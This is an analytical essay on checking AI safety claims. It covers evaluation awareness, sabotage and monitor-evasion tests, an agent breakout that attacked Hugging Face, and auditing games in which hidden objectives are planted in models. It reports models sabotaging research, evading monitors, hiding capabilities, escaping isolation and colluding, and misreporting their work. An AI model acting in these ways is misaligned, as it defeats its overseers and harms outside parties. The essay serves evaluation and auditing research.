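> There is a 2 percent probability that between 24 July 2026 and 23 January 2027, at least one Opus 5 agent run by Anthropic will enter a computer system outside the company without the system owner's permission. Two named outside reviewers will decide from the complete logs whether this happened.

The 2 percent figure is invented, but anyone could score such a forecast. If no break-in occurs, it gets a Brier score of 0.0004, while a rival forecast of 20 percent gets 0.04. If one does occur, the scores are 0.96 and 0.64. A single forecast would establish little, but a developer that published a dozen with every model would soon have a track record.

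The forecast also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the record of earlier models. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests since April. A forecaster who had known this a week earlier would probably have started from a probability well above 2 percent.

The rewritten forecast is about a break-in, while the original rating was about catastrophe. The score doesn't show that a model with few break-ins is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, so that claim would still need a separate argument.

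### Conditions that never arise

Some of the relevant behaviour is easy to count. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it checked. In one case, Opus 5 had instructions not to fetch web pages with a particular command-line tool, but it reasoned that the rule didn't apply, used the tool and didn't tell the user. During a test, an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

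The claim about authorised scope is therefore already false if read literally. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, arguing that these actions served the user's task and don't reflect significant risk. That distinction is reasonable, but it replaces "will not" with a claim about how often and how seriously the model oversteps.

The rate of 0.01 percent also covers only what the monitors caught, and monitors may well miss the actions that a model tried hardest to hide. Temperature forecasts don't have this problem, because thermometers don't miss the hottest days.

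Nobody knows what Opus 5 would do if it controlled Anthropic's monitoring systems and could be sure no one would check. It would be reckless to create that situation to find out. Testers can simulate it, but they would learn only how the model behaves in a simulation.

Philosophers found a related problem with simpler objects. The obvious way to define a disposition is by what would happen under a test condition, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. This definition fails for *finkish* dispositions, which vanish when their test condition occurs. C. B. Martin (1994), in *Dispositions and Conditionals*, imagined an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor touches a live wire and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live until it is touched, but nobody could discover this by touching it. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who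 would make a fragile glass unbreakable as soon as anything struck it.

Opus 5 has something like Martin's device. When its safety filters detect certain dangerous requests, they can pass the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who sends such requests to the finished product may be measuring Opus 4.8 without realising it. Anthropic ran its tests with and without the filters, and found that results were slightly worse on some measures with the filters on, because Opus 4.8 is less well behaved. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, because Opus 4.8 is also less capable.

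Lewis's solution was to ask whether the glass would break if it kept the property that makes it fragile for long enough after the blow. AI testers can do almost exactly this by switching off the filters and running identical copies of a model, whose numerical settings stay fixed throughout the test. Strictly finkish dispositions are therefore a manageable problem for developers, but outsiders with access only to the finished product can't switch off the filters.

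The word "unnoticed" causes more trouble, because a tester who watches the model removes the condition he wants to study. The model keeps its disposition, unlike the wire, but has no occasion to show it. At best, the tester can try to convince the model that nobody is watching, and the result then depends on whether he succeeds.

### How well models recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*), whereas a protein folds the same way whether or not it is a CASP target. CASP keeps the answer secret from the predictors, but testers of an AI's dispositions also have to keep the test secret from the model whose behaviour they are predicting.

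The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did this less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, reversing a recent trend, but could not explain why. Opus 5 may suspect tests less often, or it may be less likely to mention its suspicions.

Testers can also ask the model directly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. It ran the simulation on summaries of tasks from its staff's real use of Anthropic's coding tool. If a model can still tell the simulation from real use when the task is the same, the clues must be in the simulated surroundings rather than the task.

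UK AISI used an improved version of this approach to test a pre-release version of Opus 5, and Anthropic printed its account of the tests word for word. In one test, each model worked as a research agent that could sabotage AI safety research. In a second, UK AISI placed the model in a session where sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue. UK AISI also asked each model to tell records of real use from synthetic copies, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

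| Model | Tells real use from a copy | Carries on with sabotage | Reasoning and output disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Opus 5 sabotaged nothing in the first test and continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 samples in the second. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8 percent of runs in the first and 2.8 percent in the second. It was also the best at telling real use from a copy, so a sceptic could say that it behaved well because it detected the test.

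The other rows fit that explanation poorly. Mythos 5 was second best at recognising real use but had by far the worst record on sabotage, while Opus 4.7 was worst at recognising real use but had one of the better records. With only five models, all from one company, the table can't show whether the explanation is right, but it suggests that the ability to recognise a test doesn't by itself make a model behave well. The published rating also conveys little, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Opus 5 the same "very low" in their cards despite rates of 13.6 and 0.1 percent.

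UK AISI says it can't be confident that good results in its tests represent behaviour in real use. Every model could tell the tests from real use when asked, and there is some evidence that models that suspect they are being tested can act on that suspicion without mentioning it.

A third method is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic does this with a natural language autoencoder, a program that translates the numerical activity into short phrases. In one task, Opus 5 audited expenses and noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would note the overlap in its report, but it did not do so. At the same point, the program produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic found many examples of this kind, but mostly in an early version of Opus 5 and in transcripts that its monitors had already flagged.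 Unspoken awareness of being graded therefore probably occurs, but these examples can't be used to estimate how often.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Anthropic gives its models real computers in isolated environments, copies of its own code, and 163 scenarios that begin with real sessions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that replaying real conversations to a new OpenAI model brought its evaluation awareness much closer to the level in real use. But this works best for ordinary conversations. A good opportunity for sabotage is rare in real use, so when one appears, it is some evidence that the model is being tested.

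### When the system can choose the cases

Failures in aircraft software are rare, but the software doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. A model that can recognise tests might misbehave only outside them, in which case the usual statistics for rare events would greatly underestimate its failure rate.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect's size. Suppose a model scores each situation on how real it looks, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width for tests and for real use. If the model can pick the real case out of a pair 95 percent of the time, the two averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. Now suppose the model misbehaves only when a situation looks more real than 99.9 percent of tests do. It will misbehave in 22 percent of real cases but in only one test out of 1,000, which is about the rate at which Opus 5 continued sabotage. If its accuracy were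 72 percent, like Opus 4.7's, it would misbehave in only about 1 percent of real cases under the same rule.

Nobody has shown that any Claude model follows such a rule. UK AISI also measured how accurately the models recognise tests by asking them, and they may notice less when they aren't asked. But the calculation shows that the same test result becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

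Developers can partly address this problem by showing that the model could do little harm without being caught. This is a claim about capability, so testers can score it in the usual way. In SHADE-Arena, a set of 24 long tasks, testers instruct the model to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. In LinuxArena, a similar test on realistic computer systems, it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is that the model is unable to undermine its own assessment.

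That argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among its most capable models at completing covert tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The tests also assume that the model is trying to succeed, but a model that had the goal of being trusted would have a reason to fail them on purpose.

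### Who runs the tests

CASP gives its targets to anyone who registers, and outside judges assess the predictions. By contrast, Anthropic itself ran most of the tests of Opus 5. In the main test, AI models acted as the investigators in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and Mythos 5 scored each session on several dozen qualities. Anthropic's staff also read hundreds of transcripts.

When one Claude model judges another, the two may share a blind spot. Scoring a weather model against the reanalysis that trained it has the same weakness. The scores from the Claude judge also have little absolute meaning, because they depend on which scenarios Anthropic included. Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparing models. Opus 5 scored better than its predecessors on most measures, but that doesn't show it is safe.

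As an unusual extra check, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the draft assessment of Opus 5 was fair. Mythos 5 answered that the draft was honest but had two main shortfalls, one being that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic revised the draft and published the review. Such a check can catch omissions, but it was not independent, because Anthropic also made Mythos 5.

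One outside judge is METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes was very low but not negligible, but it called several parts of the argument weak without more analysis and experiments. For a separate review of Anthropic's February section on automated research, METR saw a draft of the internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

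This is more access than most outside reviewers get in any industry, but it depends on the developer's consent. Nobody can demand the logs of a company's internal agents the way anyone can download CASP's predictions. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) withheld text that it thought could reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse its models, and it asked METR to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. Readers can see METR's opinion but can't check it against the withheld text.

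### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

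Williams and colleagues came closest to publishing a forecast of the attack. They had predicted how often an OpenAI model would misbehave in 20 specific ways, but their forecasts concerned ordinary ChatGPT conversations and their data ended in March, so the attack is not evidence for or against those forecasts. A rating such as "very low" would have been no more useful, because both its defenders and its critics could have claimed that the attack supported them.

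The people who set up the test did make a prediction of a sort, by treating the agents as isolated. They could have written it down in a form that outsiders could score:

- No agent in this test will connect to a machine outside the test network.
- No agent will exchange messages with another.
- If either happens, we will know within 24 hours.

The first two statements turned out to be false, and the third would almost certainly have failed too. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

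All three statements are about the safeguards around the agents, so they are much easier to score than a claim about what the agents would do. The operators can look for connections and messages without knowing the agents' motives. The statements are also useful to an outsider, who mainly wants to know whether an agent can reach her computers.

Forecasters would also need to specify how to count failures. The 700 agents shared messages and probably influenced one another, so their failures were not independent. Someone who had predicted that one agent in 1,000 would join an attack could look wrong by a factor of almost 600 if each agent is counted separately, or unlucky once if the attack is counted as a single event.

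In this incident, knowing that they were being scored apparently encouraged the agents to break the rules, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that it makes models behave better. METR found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scoring program worked. If recognising a test can make behaviour worse as well as better, testers can't correct for it by assuming that the real rate of misbehaviour is higher than the one they measured.

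### Trusting without an answer key

These requirements may seem too demanding, since many dispositions show in ordinary behaviour. People can learn that a colleague is careless by working with them, without a secret test, and millions of conversations with a model are a far larger sample than most people have of their colleagues. METR relied partly on this kind of evidence, saying it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

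The reply works well for carelessness, flattery and false claims to have finished a task, because occasions for them arise every day. It works much less well for covert misbehaviour. A few weeks without reported incidents are evidence of good behaviour only if somebody would have noticed bad behaviour, and Anthropic's models had been breaching outside organisations since April, though the company did not disclose it until the end of July. Ordinary users also rarely give a model the access it would need for serious sabotage.

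People also trust each other without an answer key to check their judgement against. A bank doesn't know what a cashier would do alone with an open vault. It hires her on her references and record, but it still counts the money, keeps the vault locked and requires two people to open it. Banks take these precautions because they don't fully trust their judgement of character, and developers can copy most of them.

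A bank's judgement of a cashier's character is harder to copy for an AI model. The bank knows roughly what tempts people and how they behave when they are hiding something, because the cashier is much like everyone else it has employed. It has no such experience with a model released last month. A cashier also can't be replaced overnight by a new version with the same name, or act in 1,200 places at once. But testers can put a model through the same temptation thousands of times and wipe its memory after each one, as UK AISI in effect did with Opus 5, which no bank can do with a cashier. Testers can therefore run better experiments than employers can, but have less reason to expect the results to carry over to real life.

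The most ambitious reply is that *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, could supply the missing ground truth. If researchers could tell from a model's parameters that it would hide its actions when unobserved, they could establish this without relying on its behaviour or creating the dangerous condition. The model's ability to recognise tests would also matter much less.

Current methods are more limited. The phrases that Anthropic extracted from Opus 5 relate to what the model was processing during a particular task, and are little evidence of what it would do in a new situation. They can also be hard to interpret. When Opus 5 wrote notes for its own later sessions, the extraction program produced the phrase "self-preservation". Anthropic doesn't consider this alarming, because the phrases read like descriptions of a document and didn't express a wish to survive.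 That is plausible, but another researcher could interpret the same phrases differently, and neither would have a known answer to check against. To learn how far to trust such methods, researchers need models whose hidden dispositions they already know, and the surest way to get one is to plant the disposition themselves.

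## Testing auditors on models with planted behaviours

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers call the trained model a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. The team that planted the behaviour knows the right answer, so it can score the auditors much as CASP scores predictors.

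The score measures the auditors, not any model that a company wants to release. Airports run a similar test when they send a fake bomb through a scanner. A screener who catches nine fakes out of ten is probably good at the job. The airport learns how far to trust him when he finds nothing, but not what is in the next suitcase.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Several later games follow one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the secret aim of getting high scores from its reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues explain the method in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). The model first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as higher scores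 for answers that end with a film recommendation. Further training taught it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues held five biases out of the further training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did the same when they rebuilt the model from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Their version exploited the held-out biases too, so it had apparently learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

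Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its aim, and three found it. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights (its numerical settings) and training data. This suggests that access matters, but a single team may have failed for other reasons. The training data included the invented documents, so a team with access could read about the biases directly. An auditor of an ordinary model can't expect to find its faults described in the training data.

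Some methods that had worked on the original model almost never worked on the rebuilt one. Having the model write the user's next message had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 percent of attempts on the original, and having it complete a third-person sentence about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4 percent. A method that works on one model with a planted behaviour may therefore fail on another with the same behaviour.

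### AuditBench

Comparing auditing methods properly takes many models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

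All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from invented documents that described it. Early versions often confessed to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further on answers that didn't reveal it. They used a method called KTO for half of the models, which also included confessions as examples of what to avoid. These models confessed less often than the rest.

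The auditor in AuditBench is also an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target model and usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups and ran each one 16 times on every target model.

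| What the auditor could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

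In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues from there. Steering changes the model's internal activity, here towards a pattern linked to honest answers. Steering hurt the audits because the steered models often output false confessions, and the auditor then investigated faults that didn't exist.

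The way a behaviour was planted made about as much difference as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger KTO training. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool improved on chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

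Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned it from documents. The documents were plain text, so a tool that has the model write plain text was well suited to bringing the behaviour out. A real model's faults may not come from such documents, so the 58 percent average probably overstates how well the tool would work on real models.

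The scoring is generous too, since one right guess in ten counts as a success and there is no penalty for the nine wrong ones. A company that received ten suspicions about its new model, with no indication of which to believe, would still have most of the investigation to do.

### Why good tools can fail in an auditor's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own but didn't help the auditor. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

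The auditor never used the text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The version without a helper succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on behaviours that the version with a helper found reliably.

A tool could also distract the auditor. In runs where the auditor read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of them it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the auditor found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the auditor's success on a model with strong views about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

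The auditor could draw the wrong conclusion even from good evidence. One planted behaviour was to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this clearly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

Tools sometimes helped the auditor succeed. On one model with a planted scepticism of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one, so some of the gain may come from tuning the tools to it.

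A cleaner example is praising only Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that was not used for development. The auditor rarely found it through chat, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. When a tool had the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

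### Games with innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. This false-positive rate matters a great deal to anyone who has to act on an audit.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 new models have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit catches 58 percent of them, like the best set-up in AuditBench. If it never flags a safe model, 942 models pass, of which 42 are dangerous. Passing the audit then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. With the 22 percent success rate from the hardest group, passing lowers it only to about 8 percent. If the audit that catches 58 percent also flags one in five safe models, it raises 180 false alarms and 58 correct ones, so about three out of four flags are wrong.

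*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a blind auditor that examined 14 AuditBench models and the original Llama. Its false positives were mostly vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. A reader can easily discount these, but not a false accusation of sabotage.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Anthropic ran in January 2026. Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. The saboteurs were not trained to evade an audit. Petri generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models.

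Bowman got all five right, which someone flipping a coin for each model would do one time in 32. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model, so his average Brier score was at most about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for an auditor who said 50 percent every time.

Without Bowman, the automated audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but the overall summary and the average scores did not show it. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

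The benign models made the game harder than a real audit, because they behaved worse than the models Anthropic sells. If they had behaved as well, the average scores would have been enough to identify every saboteur. But the saboteurs also damaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the game easier by giving Bowman more chances to catch them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at UK AISI in which auditors tried to identify models that were hiding capabilities. The auditors classified one of five models correctly and wrongly judged all three benign models to be hiding capabilities. With more access, they then classified two of five correctly. Taylor, Black and colleagues add that ten models, five of them from a practice game, and a single team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

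### How the games compare with CASP

Anthropic's three catches out of three also can't rule out a detection rate as low as 37 percent, because an auditor with that rate would still catch three saboteurs in a row 5 percent of the time.

AuditBench's 896 runs for each set-up cover only 14 behaviours. For judging how an auditor would do on a new behaviour, the effective sample size is closer to the number of behaviours than to the number of runs. The 16 runs on each model mostly repeat the same test, and the four models with the same behaviour are closely related. The auditor found the animal-welfare behaviour almost every time and missed others almost every time. CASP, by comparison, has about a hundred targets a round.

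The people who plant a behaviour also decide how hard it is to find, whereas CASP's organisers don't decide how a protein folds. A company that wanted a flattering result could plant something obvious. UK AISI reduced this temptation by having a team that was trying to defeat the auditors plant the behaviours, with a referee to enforce the rules. In its sabotage game, Anthropic trained the models, supplied the auditor and reported the result. Treutlein and colleagues openly said they had tested only an easy case, but nobody outside the company had set the difficulty.

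The field is also small. Samuel Marks is an author of the original game, its replication, AuditBench, the sabotage game and UK AISI's game. The five results therefore come from a less varied group of researchers than a reader might expect, though this doesn't suggest misconduct any more than CASP's overlapping roles do.

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues avoided this limit by having AI agents audit the model from Marks's game. Researchers can wipe an agent's memory and run it again with a different tool.

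But leaks are a problem again when the auditors are AIs. AuditBench's 14 behaviours and its training data are public, so a future auditor may have been trained on the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A capable auditor might also find the answers by inspecting the test software.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes precautions against this. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, looked for flaws planted in models that make medical predictions. Its only tool was a calculator that could query the model, and it had no access to files or the internet. The researchers checked beforehand that flawed and clean models answered every query in the same form. They also recorded every query and read those in which the auditor seemed to be looking inside the tool.

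A repeatable audit can still give unstable results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on two ordinary models while varying the background material the auditor received. One measure rated, from 1 to 10, how much the model cheated on coding tasks it could not honestly complete. With one auditor-target pair, giving the auditor an example codebase lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, records of the target's past behaviour raised it from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that kind of increase appeared even when the auditor received only the summary of a related benchmark.

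These models had no planted behaviour, so Slater and colleagues had no known correct answer to compare the figures with. For the other two behaviours they studied, they found no consistent effect of the extra material.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these games is that a behaviour trained into a model on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident. If so, an auditor's score on models with planted behaviours could be a poor guide to how well they would do in real audits.

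Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be too easy to audit. Training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural fault could be spread more widely. They argue that nobody knows which kind of planted model best resembles future ones, so researchers should test auditing tools on many kinds and distrust any tool that works on only one. That is a sound way to compare tools, but the 58 percent figure is still not an estimate for real models.

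In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily a tool can find it. They planted three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk was then probably due to the training method.

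One of their tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly on the quirk, and 16.3 percent of the time in models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8 percent for the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training.

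This is good evidence that the usual planting methods make such tools look better than they are, but the effect isn't consistent. One tool still identified a quirk fairly well after the realistic training. Mixing in unrelated data, which should imitate ordinary training, made quirks harder to find in some cases and easier in others. Szablewski and colleagues also caution that their models are small and their quirks harmless.

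Planting can also make a behaviour artificially hard to find, because the training may damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines one published collection whose models kept only 85.7 percent of the original model's score for chat quality. In another collection, the researchers found that a simple tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. An auditor who fails on a damaged model might therefore do better on an undamaged one. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the collections that measured only the planted behaviour, although Sheshadri and colleagues reported checking whether its models had become worse at following instructions.

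The answer key may be wrong if the planting didn't work, and an auditor who finds nothing may then be right. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more than the original model did. But they also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of these and kept only the seven that clearly showed the stated behaviour under criteria fixed in advance.

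Games about deliberate deception may understate or overstate how well auditors would catch deception that wasn't planted. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to hide its abilities may be harder to catch than one that came to do so by accident. Treutlein and colleagues worry that their saboteurs may have been easier to catch than natural ones, because theirs revealed their aims when the auditor prefilled an answer or read their private reasoning, and a natural saboteur might not. But they note that Bowman also caught every saboteur in the act, so his verdict probably didn't depend on these confessions.

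A failure in an easy game is therefore more informative than a success. If Bowman had missed saboteurs that made no effort to hide, Anthropic would have had strong reason to distrust its audits. Catching them shows only that the audits can detect sabotage that is easy to find.

Kane and colleagues tested their method on behaviours that nobody had planted. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly.

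Other researchers had searched many prompts and found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5 percent of the parameters change, the false claims about code reached 64 percent of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

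This test addresses the objection because the behaviour was natural and the answer came from someone else's work. But Kane and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for, and they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The answer is also less certain than it would be for a planted behaviour, because failing to find angry outbursts doesn't prove that the model never has them.

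## Forecasting misbehaviour before release and checking it afterwards

Researchers can check a prediction about a planted behaviour because they know what was planted. If a misbehaviour is common enough to count, they can also check predictions about it against ordinary use within weeks of a model's release. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make such predictions by replaying old conversations to a new model. They call this deployment simulation, and it is the closest of the substitutes tried so far to a weather service's routine.

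### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues then proceed as follows.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
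4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, another AI model that decides whether a reply shows it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web.

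The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, programmers who use the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are about consumer chat. They cover only one reply per conversation, though simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

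A real person wrote the messages in a replayed conversation, so the model has few clues that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of the model's own behaviour came from tests. The copies labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each type of conventional test and 5.4 percent of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

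### The forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses on a public website for research plans:

- The simulation is more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did.
- It is more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003 percent of ChatGPT traffic.

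The first hypothesis uses the same baseline as weather forecasters who guess that tomorrow will be like today. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
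| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, because it predicted a large fall in a behaviour that became three times as common.

The simulation scored better than "same as GPT-5.2" on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the first hypothesis was not supported (p = 0.66). If neither method has an advantage, the difference between their scores in each category could equally well have had the opposite sign. To calculate the p-value, Williams and colleagues tried all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of signs, and 66 percent of them were at least as good for the simulation as the real result.

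The simulation was more accurate than the Challenging Prompts on six of the nine categories where both methods gave an estimate (p = 0.047). The prompts were a fairly weak baseline, because Williams and colleagues converted prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through just three earlier models.

The paper reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether a category's real rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), compared with 7 (54 percent) for the Challenging Prompts. These cases are pooled over three releases and include only categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nine of them are hindcasts. Only four are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right about all four and the prompts about two.

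Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the prompts seven. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but by less than the percentages suggest.

A comparison of how well two methods predict direction can reasonably leave out small changes, because nobody can tell which way a rate moved if it hardly moved. Leaving them out is misleading when the baseline is "same as last time", because it favours any method that predicts change. The simulation beat that baseline in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 that didn't. A developer deciding on a release doesn't know in advance which rates will move.

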